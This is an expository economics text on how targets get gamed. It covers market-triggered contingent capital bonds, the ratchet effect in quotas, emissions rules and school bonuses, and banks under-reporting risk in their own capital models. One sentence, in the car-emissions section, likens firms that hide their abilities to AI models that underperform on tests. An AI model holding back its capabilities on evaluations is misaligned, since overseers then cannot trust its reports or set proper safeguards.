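A trigger could also depend on the combined value of the shares and the convertible bond. In the example, this value is A − 90 whether or not the bond converts. Prescott objects that bank debt trades much less than shares do. His deeper objection is that if conversion makes the bank itself more valuable by relieving it of debt, as supporters expect, the combined value also jumps at conversion and the original problem returns.

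### When trading never stops

In 2019 the *Journal of Finance*, which had published Sundaresan and Wang's article, printed a correction by Pennacchi and Tchistyi. *On Equilibrium When Contingent Capital Has a Market Trigger* claims that the theorem's proof contains an error. The bond and the new shares have to be equal in value only at the moment of conversion. Before then, the bond can be worth less than the shares it will become, so a contract can penalize the owners and still produce a single price. Paul Glasserman and Behzad Nouri reached the same conclusion independently.

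The reasoning assumes that shares trade continuously and that the value of the bank's assets moves without sudden jumps. Suppose n = 2 and the assets are falling from 110. The bonds cannot convert at 106, because a converted share would be worth 5.33, above the trigger of 5. They also cannot convert as late as 103, because a converted share would be worth 4.33, and a price that moves without jumps would already have passed through 5. The bonds therefore convert when assets first reach 105, where a converted share is worth exactly 5. Since a bank with assets of 103 has already converted, traders' beliefs cannot determine which of two outcomes occurs.

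This does not make the worked example wrong. Pennacchi and Tchistyi accept that models with a single date, or without uncertainty, can have several equilibria. They dispute that this result extends to a market with continuous trading.

Continuous trading helps less when the contract favours the bank's owners. With n = 0.5, a converted share is worth 5 only when assets have fallen to 97.5. But if the bond falls due tomorrow and assets are worth 99, the unconverted share is worth about 3, which is below the trigger, yet conversion would lift it above 5. In their 2015 paper, Pennacchi and Tchistyi attribute this problem to the lump sum due at maturity. With a perpetual bond, the bank's owners owe only interest until conversion, so the share price can stay above 5 until assets reach 97.5. They find that perpetual bonds have a unique equilibrium under realistic conditions, and that one is more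 likely when the bank's assets are riskier or when the bank may buy the bonds back. The result matters in practice because 57.5% of the 187 bonds in a sample of issues from 2009 to early 2015 were perpetual.

Berg and Schliephake (2024), in *Market-Triggered Contingent Capital with Incomplete Information*, answer that trading is not continuous, especially in a crisis, when exchanges may suspend a bank's shares or close. If traders know the asset value A and can trade only at separate moments, two prices are possible again. They rule out the second price by assuming instead that nobody knows A exactly. Each trader has a private estimate of A and must buy or sell without knowing what the others will do.

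A trader whose estimate is far below 101 is sure that the bond will convert, and sells. A trader with a slightly higher estimate knows that many others probably have low estimates and will sell, so selling is the better choice for this trader as well. The same reasoning runs downwards from very high estimates, where everybody buys. The two chains of reasoning meet at one asset value, below which the bond converts. As the errors in the estimates shrink towards zero, that value approaches

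90 + (n + 1)(6 + 2 × 5)/(n + 2),

which is 102 for n = 2. At 102 a share is worth 6 without conversion and 4 with it. The trigger of 5 lies halfway between them, so a trader who thinks the two outcomes equally likely is indifferent between buying and selling. Even this single equilibrium converts some bonds that need not convert. A bank with assets of 101.5 would have a share worth 5.50 if its bond stayed a bond.

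The private estimates must also be accurate compared with what everyone knows, such as yesterday's share price. If α is the precision of the public information and β that of the private estimates, where precision is one divided by the variance of the error, Berg and Schliephake guarantee a single equilibrium when

(α/β) × √(α + β) ≤ √(2π) / [(1 + n)(5n − 6)].

The right-hand side is about 0.21 for n = 2 and 0.036 for n = 4. Doubling the number of new shares therefore makes the requirement almost six times as strict, which limits how severely a contract can punish the owners. The current share price is also public information. Where traders can make their orders depend on it, the result requires enough uninformed trading to keep the price from revealing what the informed traders know. This condition is awkward because the proposal relies on share prices to reveal the state of a bank.

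| Market | Contract favours bondholders (n = 2) | Contract favours owners (n = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Trading at separate moments, asset value known | Two prices for some asset values | No price for some asset values |
| Continuous trading, bond with a fixed maturity | One price | No equilibrium |
| Continuous trading, perpetual bond | One price | Usually one price |
| Trading at separate moments, private estimates only | One price if the estimates are accurate enough | No price for some asset values |

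### A regulator who reads the price

A regulator could watch the share price and decide case by case whether to convert a bond. Bond, Goldstein and Prescott's model of the company board also fits this kind of decision. A share's underlying value is what it would be worth without conversion. Suppose the regulator wants to convert the bond only if this value is below 5, has no information besides the share price, and knows that conversion adds 2 to the value of a share.

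As with the board, the same price can reflect two underlying values. A share price of 5.50 could reflect a value of 3.50 with conversion expected, or 5.50 without it. No set of prices can resolve this. If two underlying values led to the same price, the regulator would treat them alike, so their prices would have to differ by as much as the values do. If every underlying value had its own price, the regulator could identify each value and convert the bonds only when it was below 5, but then values of 3.50 and 5.50 would both lead to a price of 5.50. Bernanke and Woodford's central bank faced the same contradiction when it followed private forecasts.

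If conversion lowers a share's value by 2, the regulator does better than a fixed trigger, at least in theory. Suppose the underlying value is 6 and traders fear a conversion, so the price drops to 4. A fixed trigger of 5 would then convert the bond, as they feared. A regulator who understands the market would reason that a share with an underlying value of 4 would trade at 2, conclude that this one has an underlying value of 6, and not convert the bond. Traders who foresee this have no reason to fear conversion, and in the only equilibrium the regulator acts correctly.

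For cases where conversion adds value, Bond and his co-authors propose adding a market for tickets that pay 1 if the regulator converts the bond and nothing otherwise. If the share price is 5.50, a ticket price of 0.95 then suggests an underlying value near 3.50, while a ticket price of 0.05 suggests 5.50.

### What happened in the laboratory

No bank had issued a bond with a share-price trigger, so economists tested these predictions on students. Davis, Korenok and Prescott (2013), in *An Experimental Analysis of Contingent Capital with Market-Price Triggers*, ran 34 sessions with 424 undergraduates at Virginia Commonwealth University in 2010 and 2011. In each trading period, ten traders received two units of an asset and a loan, and had 110 seconds to buy and sell. The asset's underlying value varied between $2 and $8 in laboratory money from period to period. The asset was worth its full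 underlying value to six traders and 60 cents less to the other four. Each trader knew their own valuation but not which group they were in.

In the sessions with a fixed trigger, conversion was automatic if the median price was below $5. Conversion added $2 to the value of each unit in some periods and removed $2 in others. In the other sessions, three more students acted as regulators. They saw only the median price and earned $10 for converting when the underlying value was below $5, or for not converting when it was higher. The experimenters implemented one of the three decisions at random. Some of these sessions also had a ticket market. For comparison, each session began with five periods when conversion was impossible.

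In those opening periods, prices differed from the underlying value by only 14 to 28 cents on average, and the traders who valued the asset more ended up with 93% to 98% of the units. With a fixed trigger and a conversion that added $2 to the asset's value, the average pricing error grew by $1.41 for underlying values from $4.40 to $4.99, and the share of units held by those traders fell by 23 percentage points. Part of this error was unavoidable. An asset with an underlying value of $4.80 is worth $6.80 after conversion, so any price low enough to cause conversion is at least $1.80 too low. When conversion removed $2, the average error grew by 43 cents for underlying values just above the trigger.

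An error in the following table means a conversion that should not have happened or a missing one that should have.

| Effect of conversion and underlying value | Errors with fixed trigger | Errors with regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Adds $2, value $4.40–4.99 | 58% | 34% |
| Adds $2, value $5.00–5.59 | About 8% | 50% |
| Removes $2, value $4.40–4.99 | 0% | At least 7% |
| Removes $2, value $5.00–5.59 | 67% | 45% |

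With the fixed trigger, errors fell mostly below $5 when conversion added value and above $5 when it removed value, as the theory predicts. Traders close to the trigger could not always tell which side of $5 the underlying value was on, but that confusion alone should cause errors on both sides. The theory is less accurate about how far from $5 the errors extend. It predicts no equilibrium from $3 to $5 when conversion adds value, and two equilibria from $5 to $7 when it removes value. *Experimenting with Contingent Capital Triggers* (Prescott and Price, 2012) reports average error rates of 38% and 33% over these full ranges, with most errors in the second case occurring close to $5.

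The regulators also made many errors where the theory predicts none. When conversion removed value, they should have been able to work out the underlying value from the price, but they were wrong in 45% of the cases just above $5. Davis and colleagues suspect that many regulators applied their own cutoff, like the fixed trigger. The ticket market made prices more accurate, but it did not reduce the errors between $5.00 and $5.59. In that range, tickets traded at an average of 52 cents when conversion added value and 62 cents when it removed value, so the regulators could learn little from them where they most needed help.

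The Cleveland Fed's *Using Economic Experiments to Improve Contingent Convertible Capital Bonds* (2018) describes a second experiment, with 18 sessions and 234 volunteers in 2014 and 2015, that tested three changes intended to improve the regulators' decisions. Some regulators paid a penalty for converting wrongly, which imitated officials' reluctance to act. Others had a 50% chance of learning the true value, as a bank examiner might. A third group could pay to wait for better information, and many paid more for the delay than it was worth.

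Giving regulators their own information in some periods made prices misleading in the others, because traders did not know when the regulators had it and tended to assume that they always did. Traders therefore priced the asset as though the regulators would decide correctly, even when the regulators were uninformed and relying on the price. When conversion added value, the resulting mistakes outweighed the benefit of the periods in which the regulators knew the truth. This problem does not arise in the model by Bond and his co-authors, because its traders know how good the decision-maker's information is.

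Davis and Prescott (2017) conclude from this second experiment that regulators make fewer errors when conversion hurts the owners, and that a fixed trigger produces fewer when conversion helps them. Davis and colleagues had preferred the fixed trigger more generally, because its errors stayed within a narrower range. Both judgements fit the same data, because when conversion removed value in the first experiment, the regulators made fewer errors just above $5 but more further away.

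The experiments did not test manipulation, because they had traders and regulators but no bondholders who would gain from a conversion. Davis and colleagues mention earlier laboratory markets in which even a sizable number of manipulators had difficulty moving prices, but in those markets the asset's value did not depend on its price. The stakes were also small, since a $2 change in value was worth about 17 cents in real money.

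### The triggers that banks use

Banks issued many of these bonds but did not tie conversion to the share price. In early examples listed by Sundaresan and Wang, Lloyds set its trigger in 2009 at a core capital ratio of 5%, Rabobank set its trigger in 2010 at an equity ratio of 7%, and Credit Suisse's 2011 bond converts at 7% or whenever the Swiss regulator decides. By 2015 banks had raised over $360 billion through more than 300 issues, typically with a trigger at 7% of risk-weighted assets. According to the Cleveland Fed, every issue as of 2018 based its trigger on capital as recorded in the bank's books.

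Pennacchi and Tchistyi attribute part of policymakers' reluctance to use share-price triggers to Sundaresan and Wang's theorem. Accounting ratios avoid the feedback from traders' expectations, but banks can influence them, and troubled banks have reported better ratios than they should have.

Most of the bonds also lack the intended penalty for the owners. In a sample the Cleveland Fed cites, 55% of issues cancel some or all of the debt when the trigger is reached, so the bondholders take the loss and the owners benefit. If such a bond had a share-price trigger and a fixed maturity, it would have the same problem as the contract with n = 0.5, for which no price is consistent with the rule.

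## Targets that rise after good results: the ratchet effect

A contract fixes the share-price trigger in a bank bond, but many planners and regulators revise their targets based on past results, so a good year leads to a stricter target the next year. A party that foresees this has a reason to perform below its ability. Economists call this the ratchet effect, after the tool that turns in only one direction.

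Holding back differs from gaming because the metric stays accurate. A factory that makes 100 tonnes when it could make 120 reports its output correctly, and a carmaker that has developed a cleaner engine but doesn't use it still reports correct exhaust readings for the cars it sells. But the regulator underestimates what each company could achieve.

### Soviet quotas

Soviet planners gave each factory an output target and rewarded the manager for reaching it. A factory that met or exceeded its target got a higher one in later years. Bhaskar notes in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* that this reduced the manager's incentive to make an effort. *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies*, by Bain, Miller and colleagues, considers a bonus that pays a fixed sum for reaching the target and more for exceeding it. The paper examines the conventional view that managers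 concealed their factories' capacity by producing less than they could.

Economists have disputed whether the planners behaved this way. In 1980 David Granick claimed to have shown statistically that they did not raise targets in response to good results. *The ministry, plan changes, and the ratchet in planning* disputes this using East German data, which show planners adjusting targets after the event, partly in response to performance. It also argues that Granick's own Soviet sources suggest the same. The East German data are only indirect evidence about Soviet practice.

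### Weitzman's model

Martin Weitzman modelled the problem in *The 'Ratchet Principle' and Performance Incentives* (1980). In a simple version, a party earns b for every unit by which its output exceeds the target T, and the planner then moves the target up by a fraction L of the excess:

next target = T + L × (output − T).

Suppose the party makes one extra unit this year and then returns to its usual output. It earns b now, but next year's target is higher by L. The target after that is higher by only L(1 − L), because the planner removes a fraction L of the increase once output has returned to normal. With L = 0.4, the later targets are higher by 0.4, 0.24, 0.144 and so on. These increases add up to 1, so the party eventually gives back the whole reward and gains only from having received it early.

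With an interest rate of r, the later losses are worth b times

L/(1 + r) + L(1 − L)/(1 + r)² + L(1 − L)²/(1 + r)³ + … = L/(r + L)

today. The net reward for the extra unit is therefore

b − b × L/(r + L) = b × r/(r + L).

With r = 0.1 and L = 0.4, only a fifth of the incentive is left.

| Fraction of the excess added to the target (L) | Incentive left if r = 0.1 | Incentive left if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
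| 0.1 | 50% | 83% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 56% |
| 1 | 9% | 33% |

The right-hand column might describe a manager who expects to change jobs soon and cares little about later targets.

A planner could restore the incentive by multiplying b by five if the party has to stay. A worker who can quit might earn the large bonus and leave before the higher target applies. Bhaskar studies a case in which employer and worker both have to learn how hard a job is, as when a firm installs new equipment. He finds that no payment scheme can get the worker to make an intermediate level of effort in the first period.

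Weitzman's planner follows a known formula, whereas the regulator in Laffont and Tirole (1988) decides anew each period and can use whatever the firm has revealed. Laffont and Tirole point out that this discretion is common because contracts are costly to write and nobody can foresee every contingency. In their model, efficient firms have a strong reason to produce the same results as inefficient ones, so the regulator learns little from the results.

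### Cleaner cars

In 1970 the United States Congress required carmakers to cut the main pollutants from new cars by about 90% within five or six years, although no carmaker had yet shown how to do it. The law allowed the regulator to postpone the limits if the technology was not available, so the strictness of the rule depended partly on what the carmakers developed. *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control* (Yao, 1988) treats this kind of regulation as a game in which a firm that shows a cleaner technology to be feasible makes a stricter standard more likely.

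The incentive to hold back can be even stronger here than in Weitzman's model. Emissions standards are usually pass or fail, and buyers pay little extra for cleaner exhaust, so b is close to zero. A carmaker that reveals it can cut emissions further gains almost nothing now and pays to meet a stricter standard later. Suppose a firm that sells a million cars a year has invented a device that costs $200 per car. If the regulator requires the device from next year, the firm pays $200 million a year indefinitely, which has a present value of $2 billion at an interest rate of 10%. Hiding the invention for five years delays those payments and saves the firm about $760 million in present value.

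These figures are for a firm that cannot raise its prices. If the standard binds every carmaker, prices will probably rise and buyers will bear part of the cost. The firm still has no reason to hurry. The regulator can measure the exhaust of every car on sale, but it learns little from this about what the firm's engineers could build. The same difficulty arises with AI models that underperform on tests.

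### A laboratory test

*Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports an experiment that tested the effect with firms and workers. The game lasted more than one period and the workers had private information, so a worker who produced a lot early showed the firm that it could demand more or pay less later.

In an example with invented numbers, an able worker gains 20 this year by working at full capacity. This reveals the worker's ability to the employer, who raises next year's requirement. The worker then loses 30, so the worker does better by holding back. If a second employer can see this year's output and bid for the worker, the first cannot raise the requirement without losing a good employee. The able worker then avoids the loss of 30 and does better by working at full capacity.

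Charness and colleagues observed substantial ratchet effects without competition, and competition nearly eliminated them whether market conditions favoured the firms or the workers. This result supports the theory, but the remedy does not carry over directly to safety rules, because a carmaker that dislikes its regulator cannot switch to another without leaving the market.

### Teachers in North Carolina

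Field evidence is harder to get because low effort looks the same whether the ratchet or a badly designed target causes it. Macartney (2015) separated these causes in *The Dynamic Effects of Educational Accountability* by comparing schools that keep their pupils for different lengths of time.

From the 1996–97 school year, North Carolina paid $750 to the principal and every teacher of a school whose test scores beat a target. The bonus was $1,500 if the school beat a second target set 10% higher, which was about 5% of a year's pay for a teacher with 13 years' experience. The state based each target on the same pupils' scores a year earlier, so very high scores in grade four raised the target for grade five.

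That higher target matters to a school only if it keeps the pupils. A K-5 school sends its pupils to a middle school after grade five, and the middle school then has to meet the target. A K-8 school keeps its pupils through grade eight, so it has to meet the target itself. If teachers respond to the ratchet, K-5 schools should improve more than K-8 schools in grade five, and the gap should be smaller in earlier grades.

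Macartney used scores from 1994 to 2005 for 849 K-5 and 97 K-8 schools. The gains below, in points on the test scale, compare the years before and after the reform and are adjusted for differences in pupils, teachers and location.

| Grade | Gain at K-5 schools | Gain at K-8 schools | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.8 | 6.7 | Less than 0.1 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 7.1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 8.8 | 7.3 | 1.5 |

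Nearly all the K-8 schools were rural, so the two groups might have developed differently for other reasons. Macartney therefore subtracted the grade-four difference from the grade-five difference, which removes any trend that affected both grades equally. This left a difference of 0.99 points, or 5.9% of a standard deviation in grade-five scores. Without the adjustments for pupils and teachers, the result was 4.7%. For comparison, earlier research suggests that differences between teachers account for 8% to 15% of a standard deviation.

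The effect grew to between 1.4 and 1.7 points when Macartney kept only schools that never changed their range of grades. It was largest when he dated the reform to its actual year instead of a later one. The effect was weaker in a second comparison, between K-5 schools and schools that end at grade six, and lost statistical significance among schools with a stable range of grades. About half of the K-8 effect came from teachers who had stayed in the same grade, which suggests a change in effort. Principals also seem to have moved better teachers into the higher grades.

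Scores rose after the reform at every type of school, so the ratchet reduced the improvement without cancelling it. The grade-five gain was about a sixth smaller at K-8 schools than at K-5 schools, a much smaller loss than the four-fifths in the example with L = 0.4. But some of the gain may not have come from the bonuses, in which case the ratchet removed a larger share of their effect.

Part of the explanation may be that pupils retain some of what they learn. Suppose good teaching raises a class's scores by 10 points this year, which raises next year's target by 10. If the pupils retain 8 of those points, the school is only 2 points worse off against the new target. In Macartney's model, the ratchet effect disappears if the target rises by as much as the pupils retain, and it reverses if the target rises by less.

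The same reasoning may explain a conflicting result from business. *The Ratchet Effect*, a study of managers based on annual surveys from 2011 to 2019, finds that firms raised targets after good performance, yet managers who had performed well considered their next targets easier. The study therefore rejects the ratchet effect, with clearer evidence where long-term commitments were credible. So rising targets alone do not show that people are holding back. A chemical plant can meet a stricter target more easily if its improvement lasts. Replacing a faulty valve will reduce incidents next year as well, whereas the plant must pay for extra inspections again.

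### Fixing the target for several years

A regulator can weaken the ratchet by revising the target less often, but the effect depends on which results it uses. Suppose it applies L = 0.4 once every five years and uses only the results from the last year before each revision. An extra unit in that year raises the target for at least five years. At r = 0.1, the party earns b for the extra unit but loses about 2.4b through the higher target, so it gains by doing worse that year. If the regulator instead uses the average of all five years, the party keeps 67% of the incentive in the first year and 52% in the last, compared with 20% under yearly revisions.

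A standard that the regulator promises not to change for several years can become outdated. If the lowest feasible emissions fall by 5% a year, after five years they will be 23% below the standard. The regulator will also be tempted to break its promise, especially if a firm shows halfway through the period that it can cut a serious danger cheaply. Firms that expect the regulator to give in will still hold back improvements. In Frankel and Kartik's model, the decision-maker does better by committing to put less weight on a score, but faces a similar temptation to break that commitment.

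Macartney suggests keeping the yearly revisions but raising the target only by the part of this year's gains that carries over to the next. This removes the reason to hold back now for the sake of later targets, though an easier target may weaken the incentive to do well now. The regulator would also have to know how long improvements last, which firms usually know better.

### Following the best firm

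Japan's Top Runner programme, which began in 1999, sets energy-efficiency standards for products such as refrigerators and cars. Officials find the most efficient product on sale in a category, allow for expected technical progress, and set a level that every manufacturer must reach by a target year, typically three to ten years ahead. A manufacturer must meet the standard on average across the products it sells, so it can still sell some that fall below it.

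This changes the incentive for most firms. A manufacturer that trails the leader in efficiency has no effect on the standard, so it keeps the full benefit of any improvement that leaves it behind the leader. When the leader improves, it raises the standard, but its rivals must meet that standard too. Suppose the device that costs the leading carmaker $200 per car would cost its rivals $300. If prices rise by $300 once every car needs one, the leader gains $100 on each car it sells. If every firm's cost is the same, the leader gains nothing from the stricter standard and may still prefer to hide the device.

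Collusion removes this advantage. If all the firms agree to hold back, the best product on sale no longer shows what is feasible, and the regulator unknowingly sets a weak standard. Such an agreement is easiest to keep when there are few firms, since each can inspect the others' products and immediately see who has broken it.

Carmakers have faced accusations of this. In 1969 the United States Department of Justice accused the four largest American carmakers and their trade association of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million after finding that they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. This case was separate from the cheating in emissions tests. Daimler paid no fine because it had revealed the cartel. Rewarding the first firm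 to confess makes such agreements riskier for all their members.

A firm outside the agreement can also expose it. In the early 1970s Honda, then a small seller of cars in America, showed that its new engine could meet the limits planned for 1975. The regulator still postponed those limits by a year in 1973 because the large American carmakers, which sold most of the cars, said they could not meet them in time.

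## Bank capital rules based on the banks' own risk models

The risk in a large bank's portfolio is much harder for a regulator to measure than a car's exhaust. International rules therefore let large banks calculate their own risk, and the results determine how much capital each bank must have. Capital, which comes from shareholders, generally costs a bank more than borrowing, so a low risk figure saves it money. AI companies that measure their own models against the thresholds in their safety policies have a similar conflict of interest.

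The rules come from the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors whose standards take effect when countries adopt them. Its first agreement, in 1988, put assets into categories with fixed risk weights between 0 and 100%. A bank multiplied each asset by its weight, and needed capital of at least 8% of the total, called its "risk-weighted assets". A loan of 100 to a company had a weight of 100% and required 8 of capital, whether the company was thriving or nearly bankrupt. According to Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, the main criticism of this system was that riskier assets within a category paid more but needed no extra capital.

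Large banks had models of their own risks and data about their customers that no regulator had. After a testing exercise in 1994, the Basel Committee proposed letting banks use such models to calculate how much capital they had to hold for their trading. From 2007, a second agreement, Basel II, extended this approach to loans. Supervisors had to approve each model first, but many banks have more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, which are difficult to check thoroughly.

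### Value at risk and the multiplier

For trading, the main risk figure is value at risk, or VaR. If a bank reports a one-day VaR of $50 million at the 99% level, it expects to lose more than $50 million on only one trading day in a hundred. The figure doesn't show how much more the bank could lose on that day.

Under the original rule, required capital was normally the bank's ten-day VaR, averaged over the previous 60 trading days, times a multiplier of at least 3. A bank could therefore reduce its required capital by reporting a lower VaR. To discourage this, the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) added a check in which supervisors count the days in the last 250 on which the bank lost more than its reported VaR. An accurate model should produce 2.5 of these days, called exceptions, on average. The multiplier rises from the fifth exception onwards.

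| Exceptions in 250 trading days | Zone | Original multiplier | Current Basel multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 1.70 |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 1.76 |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.83 |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 1.88 |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 2.00 |

The current column comes from the Basel Committee's revised standard, *Internal models approach*, in the version effective from January 2023. Its multipliers are lower because they apply to a more demanding figure, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases during a period of market stress. Supervisors still count exceptions against VaR, and exceptions raise the requirement by the same proportions as before, 13% for five and a third for ten.

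Here the metric is the count of exceptions, and the first trigger is five. A bank can influence the count but can't set it directly, because the count also depends on how markets move after the bank reports its VaR. This makes the count harder to manipulate than the VaR figure.

### When under-reporting pays

Suppose a bank's true ten-day VaR is 100, so an honest report requires capital of 300 under the original rule. If the bank reports 80, it needs only 240. If its daily profits and losses follow a bell curve, it should expect about eight exceptions a year. The multiplier for eight exceptions is 3.75, which brings the requirement back to 300 (3.75 × 80). Each multiplier in the table roughly offsets the under-reporting that its exception count suggests, but the bank keeps what it saved before the exceptions arrived. Starting from a clean record, the fifth exception takes about 160 trading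 days on average, and the bank has about a one in ten chance of having fewer than five in its first year.

Suppose the bank corrects its model after a year and spends the second year under a multiplier of 3.75. It needs 60 less capital in the first year and 75 more in the second. Whether the bank gains overall depends on its cost of capital in each year.

| Situation | Saved in year 1 | Expected penalty in year 2 | Net gain |
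|---|---|---|---|
| Capital costs 10% in both years | 6 | 7.5 | −1.5 |
| Capital costs 20% in year 1 and 10% in year 2 | 12 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Capital costs 10% in both years, 50% chance of no penalty | 6 | 3.75 | 2.25 |

The second row describes a bank in trouble, which pays the most for new capital. Such a bank gains by postponing the requirement even if it will certainly pay the penalty later.

Greater under-reporting can reduce the capital a bank needs even at the highest multiplier. A bank that reports 70 instead of 100 needs capital of 4 × 70 = 280, which is less than the 300 it would need if it reported honestly. A bank in the red zone may also lose permission to use its model and have to use a harsher standard calculation, which is a stronger deterrent than the multiplier.

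Regulators cannot simply raise the penalties, because even an honest bank with an accurate model has about an 11% chance of at least five exceptions in a year. *Panel Discussion*, a set of comments that covers the 1996 rules, criticizes the framework for treating 250 trading days as independent. Bad days tend to cluster in a crisis, so an honest bank can have several exceptions within weeks. *Panel Discussion* also objects that the consequences of failing the test are vague and largely left to the regulator.

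### Evidence from trading losses

*The strategic under-reporting of bank risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) tested whether banks under-report their risk when capital is scarce. It used 497 quarterly observations from the public filings of 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. The sums at stake were large, since the capital these banks needed for trading averaged $1.7 billion in 2008, about half of what they paid in dividends.

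A bank that takes more risk should report a higher VaR, but its losses should still exceed that VaR on only one day in a hundred. If weak banks have more of these exceptions than strong ones, risk-taking alone cannot explain the difference.

An accurate model should produce 0.63 exceptions a quarter. Banks averaged 0.09 in 2002–2006, 1.52 in 2007–2009 and 0.15 in 2010–2013. So they were overcautious in calm years, perhaps because they wanted to stay in the green zone. A bank whose ratio of equity to assets fell by one standard deviation had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, after adjustment for lasting differences between banks and for market-wide shocks. Begley and colleagues estimate, under simplifying assumptions, that such a bank reported a VaR about 20% too low, as in the example above.

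Weak banks might also have had worse models that the crisis exposed. To separate bad models from bad incentives, the study compares banks by their number of exceptions in the previous three quarters. A bank with four or more will probably enter the yellow zone anyway, so it has less to lose from another exception. These banks had 2.38 exceptions in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for banks with fewer than four. The researchers found no similar jump at other thresholds. But the group with four or more had only 24 observations, and a bank with many recent exceptions may simply have a model that is still wrong.

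The effect was strongest in the quarter after Lehman Brothers failed, when accurate figures mattered most. In that quarter, the same fall in equity went with 4.35 more exceptions. But when Begley and colleagues left out the crisis years, the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero in their full comparison. The study is therefore good evidence about banks under severe pressure but weak evidence about normal times.

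Its evidence only hints at how banks did this. VaR should rise after volatile markets, but it rose less at banks with little equity. This would happen if those banks chose more convenient assumptions about volatility, for instance by using data from a different past period.

### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase is known to have changed its risk model while it was over a limit. In early 2012 its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits, held very large positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. Other traders nicknamed the London trader responsible for these positions the London Whale.

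The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) describes how trades by the bank's Chief Investment Office pushed the whole bank over its value-at-risk (VaR) limit in January 2012. Senior managers, including the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved a temporary increase in the limit. At the end of the month, the bank adopted a new VaR model for the office that cut its reported VaR by about half. This ended the breach and left room for more trading, although the positions were no safer. The bank withdrew the model in May, and the trades eventually lost at least $6.2 billion.

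The bank had begun work on the model before the breach, so the timing doesn't prove that it built the model to escape the limit. The bank's review later found that a spreadsheet had divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which probably halved the measured volatility. Staff who wanted a lower figure had little reason to look for an error that lowered it. Demos, an American advocacy group, argues that the bank should have run both models side by side for several months.

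The bank had set the limit itself, so this was not an attempt to avoid the Basel multiplier. The regulator had information about the breaches but did not act on it. Mother Jones' *I Can't Keep This Going* (2013) reports that officials told the Senate hearing they had been focusing on parts of the bank they considered riskier. One agreed that the new risk measurements should have been a red flag.

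### Evidence from German loans

Under the model-based rules for loans, the capital a bank must hold depends mainly on its estimate of the probability that the borrower will default within a year. A formula converts this estimate into a risk weight. The formula is steepest for the safest borrowers, so a small reduction in the estimate lowers required capital most for these borrowers.

Germany introduced the system gradually, which let Behn and colleagues compare estimates that determined a bank's capital requirement with estimates that did not. Of 1,603 German banks, 45 large ones applied to use their own models. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank had loans of both kinds. Two banks might also lend to the same company, with only one of them using its estimate to set its capital requirement. Since both were estimating the chance that the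 same company would default, their estimates should have been similar.

Between 2008 and 2012, for the same company in the same year, estimates of the chance of default were 22% to 29% lower when they determined capital than when they did not. Across all the loans from these 45 banks, the estimates that determined capital averaged 1.8%, and the others averaged 2.6%. Yet the loans whose estimates determined capital defaulted more often.

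The gap was largest for borrowers that banks reported as safest. The last two columns show the capital required for an unsecured loan of 100.

| Reported chance of default | Actual defaults relative to reported | Capital using reported chance | Capital using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Almost 10 times | 1.9 | 6.1 |
| 0.1–0.4% | 4.5 times | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 0.4–1.1% | 2.7 times | 6.7 | 9.4 |
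| Above 1.1% | 1.2 times | 13.5 | 14.3 |

If capital requirements had been based on actual default rates, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for the unsecured part of these loans, 76% more than the rules required.

Bad luck in a recession cannot easily explain why the estimates that set capital were too low, because the estimates that did not affect capital were not too low. It is also unlikely that the worse models were the ones used to set capital, since supervisors generally approved the better models first. Banks seem to have known about the risk, because they charged higher interest on the loans whose estimates set capital, even for the same company in the same year. However, the researchers had to infer the interest rates from other data and could do so for only a small part of the sample.

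Banks do not seem to have rewritten their old estimates. Estimates for existing loans did not change significantly when the loans moved to the new system, but estimates for loans issued in the year after the reform understated defaults in 2009 by about 0.8 percentage points more than estimates for loans issued the year before. Behn and colleagues suggest that lenders stopped recording unfavourable impressions of new borrowers, such as doubts about a company's management. They compare this to Goodhart's law. A model that was accurate before the reform will become too optimistic if staff leave such doubts out of the data they enter, even if nobody falsifies the model.

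### Why regulators still use the models

The German models that determined capital requirements were slightly better than the others at distinguishing companies that later defaulted from those that did not. Their risk estimates were too low but ranked borrowers in roughly the right order.

A regulator could not fix the banks' risk estimates by applying the same correction to every loan, because some estimates needed a nearly tenfold correction and others needed almost none. Banks with less capital also reported lower risk estimates for the same company than banks with more capital, so banks differed in how much they gamed the rules, as the chemical plants did.

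Fixed weights create a different problem by encouraging banks to make riskier loans, because they require the same capital for a loan to a safe company as for a loan to a risky one. Suppose the safe company pays 4% interest with expected losses of 0.5%, and the risky one pays 7% with expected losses of 2%. The bank earns 3.5% on the safe loan and 5% on the risky one, so it will prefer the risky loan even though a recession could make the losses on it far larger than 2%. Viral Acharya, cited by Behn and colleagues, argues that low fixed weights attracted banks to securities backed by home loans until those securities endangered the whole financial system.

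A regulator who abandons the models loses information and brings back an old distortion. Behn and colleagues do not calculate which system is better overall. They find that banks using models increased their lending by about 9% relative to other banks, particularly to companies with low reported risk. The reform was meant to encourage this lending, but these were also the borrowers whose risk the banks understated most.

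### A floor under the models' results

The Basel Committee's main remedy, agreed in 2017, is the output floor. A bank calculates its total risk-weighted assets twice, once with its models and once with standard weights, and the total it uses for its capital requirement cannot be less than 72.5% of the standard figure.

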